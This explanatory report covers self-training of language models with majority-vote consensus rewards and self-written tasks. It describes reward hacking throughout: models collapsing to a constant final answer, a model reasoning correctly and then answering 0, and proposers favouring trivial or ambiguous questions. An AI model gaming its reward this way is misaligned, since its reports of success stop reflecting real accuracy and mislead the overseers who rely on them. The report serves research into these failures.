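# How language models game rewards based on agreement among their own answers when they write their own training tasks

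## How a model can write its own tasks and grade itself by agreement

Large language models learn to reason partly through reinforcement learning. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers give it questions, have it write answers, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make rewarded answers more likely. For mathematics and programming, a separate program usually determines the reward by comparing the final answer with an answer key or running the code against tests. Since 2025, several research groups have built training systems with no answer key and no list of questions. In these systems, the model writes the questions, answers each one several times, and receives a reward for each answer that matches its most common answer to that question.

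This kind of agreement is a stand-in for correctness, but a model can learn to agree with itself more while getting fewer questions right. If it also writes the questions, it can drift towards ones that make the reward easy to earn. Researchers have documented both problems, almost entirely in small open models (models with about 0.6 to 8 billion parameters that anyone can download).

### Why developers want to do without labels

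A label is the known correct answer to a training question, and somebody has to supply it. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that many tasks, such as creative writing or long interactions with other software, have no single answer that a program could check. When people judge the answers instead, the cost rises as the model's reasoning gets longer, and the judges may need a model's help to find mistakes once tasks approach expert difficulty.

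In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) note that earlier methods without labels assumed a supply of well-formed questions, so the human work moved from writing answers to writing good problems. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) have a larger aim in *R-Zero*, because they regard dependence on human-made tasks and labels as a bottleneck to building systems more capable than people. Both papers have the model write the questions and produce the answers used to grade it.

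### The vote

For each question, the training program samples n answers from the model. Sampling means that the model picks each word partly at random, according to the probabilities it has computed, so the n attempts can reach different final answers. The program takes the most common final answer as the *pseudo-label* and treats it as correct during training. An attempt that ends in the pseudo-label gets a reward of 1, and any other attempt gets 0. This is a *consensus reward*. Some systems use a variant that grows with the number of attempts that agree. The *agreement rate* is the share of the n answers that match the pseudo-label. The pseudo-label is usually called the "majority" answer, even though it can have well under half of the votes.

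No step in this procedure checks whether the answer is right. It can work because the answer a model gives most often tends to be more accurate than a single attempt. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) showed this without any training in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled 40 answers per question from each of four existing models and kept the most common one, a method they named self-consistency. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, Google's PaLM (540 billion parameters) got 56.5% right when it took the likeliest word at every step, and 74.4% right by vote. In one example, a 60-mile bicycle trip has one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When it took the likeliest word at every step, it subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Both sampled attempts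 shown in the paper reached the correct answer, 25.

They hypothesize that the method works because correct lines of reasoning, however varied, reach the same answer more often than faulty ones do. They also found that agreement rate and accuracy rise together on GSM8K, so low agreement can be used as a sign that the model is uncertain. The benefit is smaller when a model is seldom right to begin with. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, improved only from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K.

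*Reasoning in Token Economies* (2024) models each question as a coin with a fixed chance of a correct answer. As samples accumulate, the vote converges on the right answer if that chance is above one half and on a wrong one if it is below. With nine samples and a single rival answer, a 60% chance of being right per attempt becomes about 73% for the vote, while a 40% chance becomes about 27%. The vote often does better than this on real questions because the wrong answers vary. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, when a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote if the mistakes all differ. But if 40% of the attempts make the same mistake, more sampling makes that mistake more likely to win. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the vote as a Monte Carlo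 estimate, which uses repeated random draws to estimate a distribution over answers. Because the draws come from the model, extra votes measure more precisely what the model tends to answer but add no new information about the problem.

### One training step on eight answers

Most of these systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, and five attempts give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the pseudo-label, so those five attempts each get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The mean here is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each attempt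 that gave 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The update makes the text of the five attempts more probable and the text of the other three less probable. The next time the question comes up, more than five of the eight attempts will probably give 12.

How far the model moves depends on how divided the group was. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for rewards of 0 and 1 the update equals the contrast between rewarded and unrewarded attempts multiplied by the group's standard deviation, √(k(G − k))/G, where k of the G attempts earned the reward. For groups of eight the formula gives these values:

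| Attempts that match the majority | Advantage of a matching attempt | Advantage of any other attempt | Multiplier on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 of 8 | +0.77 | −1.29 | 0.48 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | no such attempt | 0 |

In the last row every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the gradient, which the optimizer uses to decide how to change the parameters. Bay and Yearick estimate from recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous, either all right or all wrong. *DAPO* (2025) describes a training system that discards questions with unanimous groups and samples others until every group in the batch contains both right and wrong answers. It also reports that the number of questions on which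 every attempt succeeds keeps growing during training.

Those figures assume an answer key. With a key, a group of eight wrong answers earns eight zeros and produces no update. A consensus reward can produce an update even when every answer is wrong, because it rewards the most common answer. Suppose the correct answer in the example was 14, which none of the eight attempts reached. The key would leave the model unchanged, while the consensus reward would produce nearly the largest possible update, toward 12. If training continues until all eight attempts end in 12, the reward is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, so the reward on that question can no longer correct the mistake. Many GRPO runs also penalize the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself. That penalty still applies, but developers often set it low. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in the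 experiments of Chen and colleagues.

Concentrating a model's answers can help. *DeepSeekMath* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions with known answers and found that the accuracy of its majority vote rose, but the chance that at least one of several attempts was right did not. The paper concluded that training had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. A consensus reward relies on the same effect, but uses only the majority vote to choose which answer to reinforce.

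### Adding the proposer

The methods described so far still need someone to write the questions. In the systems this report covers, a *proposer* writes them and a *solver* answers them. The two can be one network in two roles, as in *Absolute Zero* (2025), or two separately trained copies of the same starting model, as in *R-Zero*. The questions form a *self-generated curriculum* because they change with what the solver can currently do.

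1. **Propose.** The proposer receives a short instruction and writes questions. In the arithmetic runs of Chen and colleagues, the only human contribution was a prompt that asked for a three-digit arithmetic problem with unpredictable-looking numbers and no solution.
2. **Sample.** The solver answers each question several times, four in their case.
3. **Vote.** The program finds the pseudo-label and the agreement rate.
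4. **Filter.** A *task check* decides which questions enter the training pool. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, keep questions of middling difficulty, with cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.7. Chen and colleagues have no safeguard on the quality of the questions.
5. **Train.** The solver learns from the consensus reward, and the proposer learns from a reward of its own, sometimes less often. Chen and colleagues usually update the proposer every fifth step.
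6. **Repeat**, with both roles slightly changed.

The loop can improve a model's accuracy. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model of 3 billion parameters, and tested it on questions with known answers. Its accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on a set of 100 linear-equation problems. They also ran two controls that help explain these gains. In one, the solver earned its reward only for putting the answer in the right format. It reached 82.6% on multiplication and 55.3% on the equations, so formatting could explain about 11 of the 16 points gained on the equations. In the other, the proposer never changed, and the solver reached 93.4% and 56.3%, which suggests that most of the multiplication gain came from the vote and little from an adaptive curriculum. Chen and colleagues report the best accuracy reached within 100 training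 steps, averaged over three runs, so their figures would not show a decline after the peak.

Chen and colleagues print a sample exchange to illustrate rising difficulty, and it also shows how an error could enter training. At step 20 the proposer wrote 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111. The solver calculated 384 ÷ 104 as roughly 3.69, dropped the decimals and answered 235 instead of about 235.69. If most attempts at that question drop the decimals in the same way, 235 becomes the pseudo-label and training reinforces the habit. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a model will keep converging on the same wrong solution, which the loop cannot correct without outside guidance.

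### What the proposer earns its reward for

The vote determines the solver's reward, but designers have to choose how to reward the proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes the usual arrangement when a real checker is available. The solver makes k attempts, a Python program or a proof checker marks each one, and the proposer's reward depends on the share that pass. This is called a *grounded reward* because the marking comes from outside the model. Systems without a checker use the agreement rate instead of the pass rate, and can reward the proposer for high agreement, low agreement, or agreement near one half.

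Rewarding agreement favours questions that are clear and solvable. *MM-Zero* (2026), a system for models that work with images, bases part of its proposer's reward on how many of the solver's attempts match the proposer's intended answer. The degenerate task under this reward is a question so easy that every attempt gives the same answer, such as 1 + 1. *MM-Zero* caps this part of the reward at 0.5 so that easy questions alone cannot earn a high total.

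Some methods reward the proposer when the solver's answers disagree, as *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) does, in order to produce harder questions. When a checker is available, a common rule sets the reward to one minus the solve rate, for tasks that the solver gets right sometimes but not always. Without a checker, rewarding disagreement also favours *invalid questions*, which are ambiguous, contradictory or missing a condition, because answers to them vary however capable the solver is.

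Rewarding agreement near one half is meant to avoid both extremes. In R-Zero, the reward peaks when exactly half of the solver's answers match the majority. Chen and colleagues use a looser rule, under which the proposer earns the full reward whenever at least two attempts agree and at least one differs. The proposer can game such rewards by writing a question with two plausible readings that the solver picks equally often. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which is about training models to use tools, objects that this kind of reward measures only how confused the solver is. That confusion also doesn't show whether a question has an answer.

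The argument for a target of one half is that an evenly split group produces the largest update under GRPO. This is a good argument when an answer key supplies the labels, but it is weaker when a vote does, because Wang and colleagues found that accuracy falls as agreement falls. A proposer that hits the target perfectly then gives the solver its largest updates on questions where the pseudo-label is not very reliable. How much this matters depends on how often the majority is wrong at that level of difficulty, and only checking the pseudo-labels against real answers can show how often that is.

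Whatever the reward's target, a proposer can keep earning a high reward by making small changes to a question that has already earned one. R-Zero and MM-Zero therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when a proposer's questions are too similar.

### Proxy reward, reward hacking and collapse

A *proxy reward* is a quantity that a training program can compute and that stands in for something the developers care about but cannot compute directly. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a small example in which a model has to translate six digits into a string of twelve using a table, but the checker reads only the last two digits of the result. A string that is wrong in its first ten digits and right in its last two gets the same reward as a correct one. Agreement is also a proxy, but an unusual one, because the solver's own answers determine the standard used to grade them.

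*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the reward's intended purpose. The term does not imply intent. GRPO strengthens whatever came before a reward, so if a shortcut earns more than solving the problem, training strengthens the shortcut. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) discusses the subject together with Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. With a consensus reward, the line between hacking and plain error is blurry. A wrong pseudo-label on one question is an error, but it becomes hacking when training shifts the model towards whatever answers are easiest to agree on, whether or not they fit the question.

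*Collapse* is a large fall in true accuracy during training, often while the measured reward stays high or rises. Researchers can't detect it from the reward curve, so they have to set aside questions with known correct answers and test the model on them during training. Yu and colleagues report that self-play methods for language models often plateau after early gains and may then deteriorate. They blame a drift towards the model's existing biases and a narrowing of the tasks, which they call diversity collapse. The tasks can narrow without any fall in accuracy, so researchers need to measure task diversity and accuracy separately.

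The solver and the proposer game the reward in different ways. A solver does it through its answers, and can do so even on questions that people wrote. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion parameters, trained by majority vote on science questions, ended up answering 0 both to a problem about dissolving sucrose and to one about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward each time because all its attempts agreed. A proposer games the reward through its choice of tasks. The solver may then answer every question correctly but learn nothing, because the questions are trivial or repetitive, or it may train on a majority answer to a question that has no correct answer. A labelled test set exposes a solver that answers 0 to everything, but finding out what a proposer has done requires reading its questions. The two kinds of gaming can also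 interact. If the solver always answers 0, a proposer rewarded for agreement receives the maximum reward whatever it writes, while a proposer rewarded for agreement near one half receives nothing.

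## Self-rewarded training: the same final answer to every question

In 2025, researchers used a consensus reward to train a solver on questions that people had written, with no proposer and no task check. They called the method *self-rewarded training* (SRT). Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model that its developers had trained on an extra trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) of mathematical text. SRT improved the model for several hundred steps. On one of the three question sets, the model then collapsed and ended up giving the same final answer to every question.

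### How the experiment worked

The researchers trained the model separately on each of three sets of problems. MATH-12K contains about 12,000 high-school competition problems. The second set contains problems from the 1983 to 2023 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a harder competition. The third, DAPO, was released with the training system of the same name and is also harder than MATH-12K. All three sets have answer keys, but the researchers used the keys only to train comparison models. They tested every model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the AMC, another mathematics competition, and averaged its accuracy over 32 answers per question.

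During training, SRT applied the consensus reward to 32 answers per question. It used RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) instead of GRPO. RLOO compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other 31. If 20 answers agree, each of them has an advantage of 1 − 19/31 ≈ +0.39, and each of the other 12 has 0 − 20/31 ≈ −0.65. If all 32 agree, every advantage from the vote is zero, as it is under GRPO. The program also subtracted a penalty for *divergence*, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the base model (the model before this training).

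### Early gains, then collapse on DAPO

At its peak, SRT had improved average accuracy on the held-out tests by about 100% relative to the base model, which was close to the result of training on the true labels. How long the gains lasted depended on the questions. The researchers repeated the runs with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with 14 billion parameters, and the pattern was similar:

| Training questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base |
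|---|---|---|
| MATH-12K | Gains similar to training on true labels | Stable |
| AIME 1983–2023 | Similar to true labels or better, over 10 passes through the set | Mixed |
| DAPO | Early gains, then collapse | Collapse |

The early gains may not all come from the vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* cites earlier experiments in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes raised scores as much as true ones, and notes that methods that work on one family of models often fail on another. Both models in the table are from the Qwen family. The collapse is easier to interpret, because the same model kept improving on the same DAPO questions when it trained on the true labels.

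On DAPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then dropped suddenly. At the same time, the consensus reward and the divergence from the base model both jumped. Divergence can be measured without labels, so its jump served as a warning that the model had moved abruptly away from its earlier behaviour just as its answers started to agree.

After 1,200 steps, the model answered every question with a few unrelated words or symbols and then the final answer 1. One test question asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5. The base model began by noting that the largest possible square root is 44 and that the root must be divisible by 5, which leads to the correct answer, 8. The collapsed model wrote the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Another question asks for the value of 2³ − 1³ + 4³ − 3³ and so on up to 18³ −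 17³. The base model incorrectly answered 4046 (the sum is 3159). The collapsed model wrote "drained", the answer 1 and "Zac".

The text could become random even though the model had learned to agree with itself, because the vote compares only the final answers. Once an answer of 1 was certain to win, the model earned the same reward for sound reasoning and for nonsense. Only the divergence penalty still favoured ordinary mathematical prose, and in this run it was too weak to keep the model writing that way.

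### Why a constant answer earns the full reward

The SRT researchers explain the collapse by noting that always giving the same answer is an optimal policy under this reward. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible response to each question. The reward for any response is at most 1, so the average reward is too. A policy that always gives the answer 1, regardless of the question, makes all 32 attempts agree every time, so its average reward is 1, the maximum.

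This argument is correct, but it applies to many other policies too. To earn the full reward on a question, a model must put all its probability on one answer, and that answer can differ between questions. Suppose there are 1,000 questions whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. There are 1,000 to the power of 1,000 ways to assign one answer to each question, and all of them earn the full reward. Of these assignments, only 1,000 give the same answer to every question, and only one gets every question right. Because they all earn the same reward, the argument doesn't explain why or when training would end at a constant answer.

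Looking at one question at a time doesn't settle this either. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that when training maximizes a majority-vote reward on a question, the probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not that answer is right. If training treated each question separately, the model would end up giving each one the answer that was most likely before training. Its accuracy would be about that of the base model's majority vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single attempt. This outcome would also require less divergence from the base model than giving the same answer to every question, so it should incur a smaller penalty.

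However, the same parameters produce the answers to every question, so a change that makes the answer 1 more likely on one question can make it more likely on others. The SRT researchers suggest that a large training set keeps supplying questions on which the model's answers don't yet agree, and that this steadily pushes the model towards a simple strategy that works on all of them.

Small numbers would have an advantage under that pressure. Suppose the model tends to guess 1 when it cannot solve a problem, and on a few hard questions 1 wins the vote with a handful of the 32 answers. Training then makes 1 slightly more likely on every question, so it wins more of them in the next round. An answer such as 3159 wins on one question, and reinforcing it does little on any other. This hypothesis would explain why the collapse is sudden and why it happened on the harder DAPO set, where votes are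 more divided, but the researchers did not measure whether it is correct.

### Why 30 problems did not cause a collapse

The researchers also used SRT to train the model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, still without the answer key, and tested it on the same problems. This is a form of *test-time training*, in which a model trains on the questions it has to answer. Here accuracy rose, levelled off and stayed high.

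By the end, for nearly every problem, the model gave the same answer each time it attempted that problem. This again maximizes the consensus reward, but the answers differed between problems and many were right. The researchers believe the model did not settle on one answer for all problems because there were so few of them. It trained on the same 30 repeatedly and soon answered each one consistently. After that, the majority vote provided almost no training signal, so there was little pressure toward an answer that worked across problems. Where the majority answer was wrong, the same process would make the model keep giving it.

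AIME problems are hard for a model of this size, yet the model did not collapse in this run, so hard questions alone are not enough to cause collapse. Collapse seems more likely with a large supply of new hard questions than with a few that the model can settle one by one. The run on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 is consistent with this, since the model went through the same limited set ten times and did not collapse. Both comparisons change more than the number of questions, though, so this explanation remains a conjecture.

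Even with this stability, the trained model's majority vote was only slightly better than the base model's on the same problems. This is what one would expect if training had mostly taught the model to give its original majority answer every time.

### Correct reasoning followed by the answer 0

The 3-billion-parameter model in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, which learned to answer 0 to science questions, collapsed in a different way. Its reasoning remained readable and often arrived at the correct result. For the sucrose problem, it multiplied 0.2 moles by 342 grams per mole and got 68.4 grams, which is the right mass. For the spinning wheel, it correctly derived the maximum speed as the driving torque divided by the friction coefficient. In both cases it then wrote 0 as its final answer. These outputs come from step 846. (The paper gives 496 updates as the length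 of every run, so this one must have gone on for longer.)

An experiment in *Co-rewarding* (2025) suggests that this milder form is not an isolated case. The paper tested models before and after collapse on programming tasks and on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Models that collapsed under a majority-vote reward in mathematics scored about as well on these tasks as before. Models that collapsed under rewards for their own confidence became repetitive and scored worse on everything. The paper attributes the difference to the models' reasoning, which stays largely structured after a majority-vote collapse.

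A majority-vote collapse can damage only the final answer, or the reasoning as well. The reward is the same in both cases because it depends only on the final answer. The damage may start with the answer and spread to the reasoning if training continues for long enough. When only the answer is damaged, the model can evidently still work through the problem, and a person reading its response might notice nothing wrong until the last line.

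### When majority-vote training works

The weak-supervision study also compared several models under the same majority-vote reward. Each model answered each of 1,024 training questions 16 times, and the most common answer became the pseudo-label. Only the first 8 answers were used to update the model.

- **Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B**, a specialized mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, improved when it trained on mathematics and when it trained on science.
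- **Qwen2.5-3B**, a general model, improved on science for a while and collapsed after about 500 steps.
- **Qwen2.5-1.5B**, the general model of the same size as the successful one, had a sharp rise in reward on science followed by a fall in accuracy.
- **Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct**, a general model from Meta, got worse at mathematics while its reward rose.

Comparing the two 1.5-billion-parameter models is informative because they share an architecture and differ mainly in how much mathematical text they trained on. In all these runs, the vote also had help that would be unavailable without labels, because before training the researchers used the answer key to remove every question that the model got right in all 16 attempts or in none. Most of the failures therefore happened on questions that the model could solve at least some of the time.

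The paper links failure to *unfaithful* reasoning, meaning reasoning that does not support the final answer, as judged by another language model. When trained on eight mathematics problems with true labels, Llama reached 99% of its maximum reward in 55 steps, and many of its correct answers did not follow from its reasoning. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps, reasoned more faithfully and improved about three times as much on a standard test. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorizing answers. If a model's final answers already depend little on its reasoning, training can presumably more easily lead it to give the same answer every time. The 0 that follows a correct calculation is an extreme case of an answer that does not depend on the reasoning before it.

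To test whether earlier training could prevent the failure, the researchers took the base version of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained it on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. Majority-vote training then produced substantial gains, but it did not when the researchers repeated the preparation with the reasoning removed from the worked solutions. The remedy depends on labels at the earlier stage, because the researchers kept only solutions that ended in the correct answer.

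These results come from models of at most 8 billion parameters and do not establish a general rule. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when training without labels works as unsettled.

### Three remedies and what they assume

The SRT researchers tried stopping training early, freezing the pseudo-labels, and training on easier questions. All three prevented or delayed the collapse, but each gives up part of the intended benefit of self-training.

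Early stopping requires some labelled questions. The researchers set aside 1% of DAPO, tested the model on it during training and kept the version with the highest score. Accuracy on the different test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small sample from one was enough to choose a nearly optimal stopping point for the others. However, all of these tests were competition mathematics, and a model trained on a wider range of questions might peak at different times in different subjects. Each subject would then need its own labelled sample. Early stopping also only keeps the best version of the model and does not help the training method improve it further.

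The second remedy fixes the pseudo-labels in advance. The researchers had the base model answer every DAPO question, stored its majority answers and trained a model to match them. Training became much more stable because a constant answer of 1 earns a reward only on questions whose stored answer is 1, so drifting towards it lowers the reward. Accuracy was comparable to that of SRT.

Experiments with deliberately wrong labels also suggest that errors do less harm when they don't change during training. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* replaced some of the correct answers with the wrong answer that the model gave most often in 96 attempts. The Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted this way. A vote would make the same kinds of mistakes, but these labels stayed fixed as the model changed. However, some of the labels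 were still correct, and the Llama models began to do worse when half were wrong.

Frozen labels cannot improve. In the SRT experiments, a model's votes became more accurate as it trained, so each round could start from better pseudo-labels than the last. Fixing the labels prevents the drift but also removes this benefit, and every mistake in the base model's vote stays in the training data. The method also assumes that the questions exist before training begins. If a proposer keeps writing new ones, a frozen copy of the solver has to answer each one, and its votes will probably get less reliable as the questions get harder.

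For the third remedy, the researchers trained the model on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected the questions either by the base model's accuracy, which requires an answer key, or by its agreement rate, which can be measured without one. Either way, the 7-billion-parameter model did not collapse in three passes through the questions, and it reached about the same accuracy as a model trained on all of DAPO with true labels. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on these questions either, although the researchers had used the smaller model to select them.

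Training may have been this stable partly because the model had nothing left to learn. The consensus reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.9, so most groups of answers were nearly unanimous and produced only small updates. The researchers think this is probably why the model did not learn to game the reward, and they warn that it still might with more training. Selecting questions by agreement rate also assumes that agreement indicates an easy question, but a question on which the model confidently repeats the same mistake passes the filter too.

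*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) keeps the difficult questions but changes how the model learns from them. It weights each answer in proportion to how often the model produces it, instead of treating only the most common one as correct. If agreement is low, it removes the rewards and penalizes all the attempts at that question. Questions with high agreement influence the update more. These rules have to work before the model starts giving the same answer to every question, because after that every question has high agreement.

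Both approaches conflict with how some systems choose their tasks. A proposer that is rewarded most when the solver's votes split evenly, as in R-Zero, learns to write the questions that the easiest-third filter discards and to which RESTRAIN gives the least weight. It also constantly produces new questions, the condition under which SRT collapsed on DAPO. Restricting the proposer to questions with high agreement would avoid some of that risk, but the solver would then train mostly on questions it can already answer.

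## Test-time training: wrong answers that win the vote and keep it

In 2025, Zuo and colleagues introduced *test-time reinforcement learning* (TTRL), a form of test-time training that uses the consensus reward. The questions usually come from a benchmark such as AIME 2024, and the program goes through them repeatedly. The SRT run on 30 AIME problems worked the same way.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists TTRL, SRT, R-Zero and the self-questioning system of Chen and colleagues under one reward formula. The vote's effects on a solver in TTRL should therefore also occur in systems with a proposer. TTRL is easier to study because its questions never change, so any error that training strengthens comes from the solver and the vote.

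### How the vote amplifies the leading answer

He and colleagues derive an idealized update for a single question. Let p be the probability that the model gives the majority answer, and let β be the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. The update that best balances reward against penalty changes p to

p · e^(1/β) / (p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

This multiplies the *odds* of the majority answer (its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers) by e^(1/β). The probabilities of the other answers all shrink in the same proportion. A real training step makes only part of this change.

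Suppose each update doubles the odds, which corresponds to a β of about 1.44. The model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, and the remaining 30% is spread over various other answers. If the wrong answer wins every vote, the probabilities change as follows:

| Updates | Odds of the majority answer | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | All other answers |
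|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 1.33 | 57% | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 2.67 | 73% | 14% | 14% |
| 3 | 5.33 | 84% | 8% | 8% |

Agreement has more than doubled, and accuracy has fallen from 30% to about 8%. If the answer that starts at 40% is correct, the same three updates raise accuracy from 40% to 84%, and the training program computes the same rewards in both cases.

Average accuracy can therefore rise while many questions get worse. If the majority is right on 60 of 100 questions with these starting probabilities and wrong on the other 40, average accuracy starts at 36% and reaches about 54% after three updates. With further training, it approaches 60%, the accuracy of the original majority vote, while the correct answer almost disappears on the 40 questions the majority got wrong.

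*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* proves that the probability of the majority answer approaches 100% with more updates, and concludes that reward hacking will follow if that answer is wrong. He et al. prove a similar theorem, assuming that the same answer wins every vote and that every update makes some progress. They also show that, at the end of training, the model gives only responses that end in the majority answer, and the relative probabilities of those responses are the same as before training.

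Both results change slightly when the penalty measures distance from the original model instead of the current one, because the best policy then stops short of complete certainty. This hardly matters in practice, since at the coefficient of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*, the odds could still grow by a factor of e^25, or about 72 billion.

To test the theorem, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of four problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They sampled 1,024 answers per step so that the vote would reliably find the model's most likely answer. On each problem, the answer that won the first vote started with 7% to 15% of the votes and won every later vote. Its share rose at each of the first ten steps and was between 98.5% and 99.8% by step 50.

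### Agreement rises faster than accuracy

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 twice, once with majority votes and once with the true answers. The agreement rate rose much faster with votes. Soon after it reached its ceiling, at around step 125, accuracy stopped improving. The paper also gives final results for two other sets:

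| Questions | Before training | Majority vote | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |

The right-hand column is an upper bound, because those models trained on the answers to the test questions. Voting clearly helped on all three sets, but on AIME 2024 the model became consistent and was still far less accurate than the one trained on true labels.

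Zuo and colleagues take a more favourable view of wrong votes. Even when the pseudo-label is wrong, most attempts may still get the correct reward, because a wrong answer that loses the vote correctly gets 0. They call this a "lucky hit". In the worked example, 30% of attempts are lucky hits at first, because they give other wrong answers and earn nothing. After three updates, the share is 8%. Lucky hits are most common when the votes are scattered, and they disappear as agreement on a wrong answer grows.

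He and colleagues tracked this with what they call *reward accuracy*, the share of attempts whose reward matches the one an answer key would give. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on about 17,000 DAPO questions. At first, majority voting matched or slightly beat training on true labels in three mathematics competitions. Then the consensus reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell.

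For the majority vote and four rewards based on the model's own confidence, they tried to prevent the decline by changing the randomness of sampling, the number of attempts, the number of questions per update and the penalty for divergence. Performance eventually got worse in nearly every setting, and even the most stable ones collapsed after roughly 1,000 steps. More random sampling kept the vote stable for longer but lowered the best accuracy the model reached.

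### Small question sets stop the collapse but keep the errors

Training on a small set of questions did prevent the collapse. He and colleagues drew sets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 questions from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Training stayed stable on the sets of 32 and 128, while all the larger sets led to reward hacking. When they repeated the runs on the three smallest sets with three random seeds, the runs with 32 questions never collapsed and those with 512 always did.

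This is better evidence than the SRT comparison between 30 AIME problems and all of DAPO, because the questions came from one source and the number of updates was the same. Repetition still varied, since the model saw each question in the 32-question set 600 times but each question in the largest set little more than once. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 questions had also diverged about twice as far from its starting point as the model trained on 32. The researchers think training on a small set changes the model's behaviour mainly on those questions, while training on a large set changes it everywhere.

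As in the SRT run on 30 problems, stable training did not guarantee correct answers. With 32 questions, agreement quickly approached 100%, including on questions where the majority was wrong. Test-time training is safer than open-ended training only in that the damage stays confined to particular questions.

The researchers also trained the model on 32 questions for which almost every initial majority answer was wrong. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 still improved, which is harder to explain by amplification alone.

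He and colleagues also compare models by how long they take to collapse. Their *Model Collapse Step* is the training step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which requires nearly unanimous wrong answers to nearly every question. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. The first collapsed at step 34 and the last at step 383. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training with true labels, with gains on AIME 2024 ranging from 0.4 to 17.1 points.

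With settings that speed up the collapse, the test used 1.19 billion generated tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for an ordinary training run. Seven related models are a small sample. The training needs no labels, but finding the exact step requires an answer key, because reward accuracy compares each reward with the true answer. The paper's description of the measure as needing no labels is therefore true only of the training.

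### The first votes can decide the winner

The theorem assumes that the same answer wins every vote. This is realistic with 1,024 attempts, but most systems use far fewer. In the worked example, suppose the program samples only eight answers and the other answers never repeat. The correct answer then gets more votes than the wrong one in about 29% of groups and ties with it in another 16%. If the correct answer wins the first vote, training raises its probability, which makes it more likely to win the next one.

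Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) study this race on multiple-choice questions in *The Race Is Decided Early!*. They used 500 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro for each of three models: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of every answer. They counted a question as locked in when one letter reached 95% probability. In the runs that they continued for 300 steps, the model's answer did not later change on any of the 1,792 locked-in questions.

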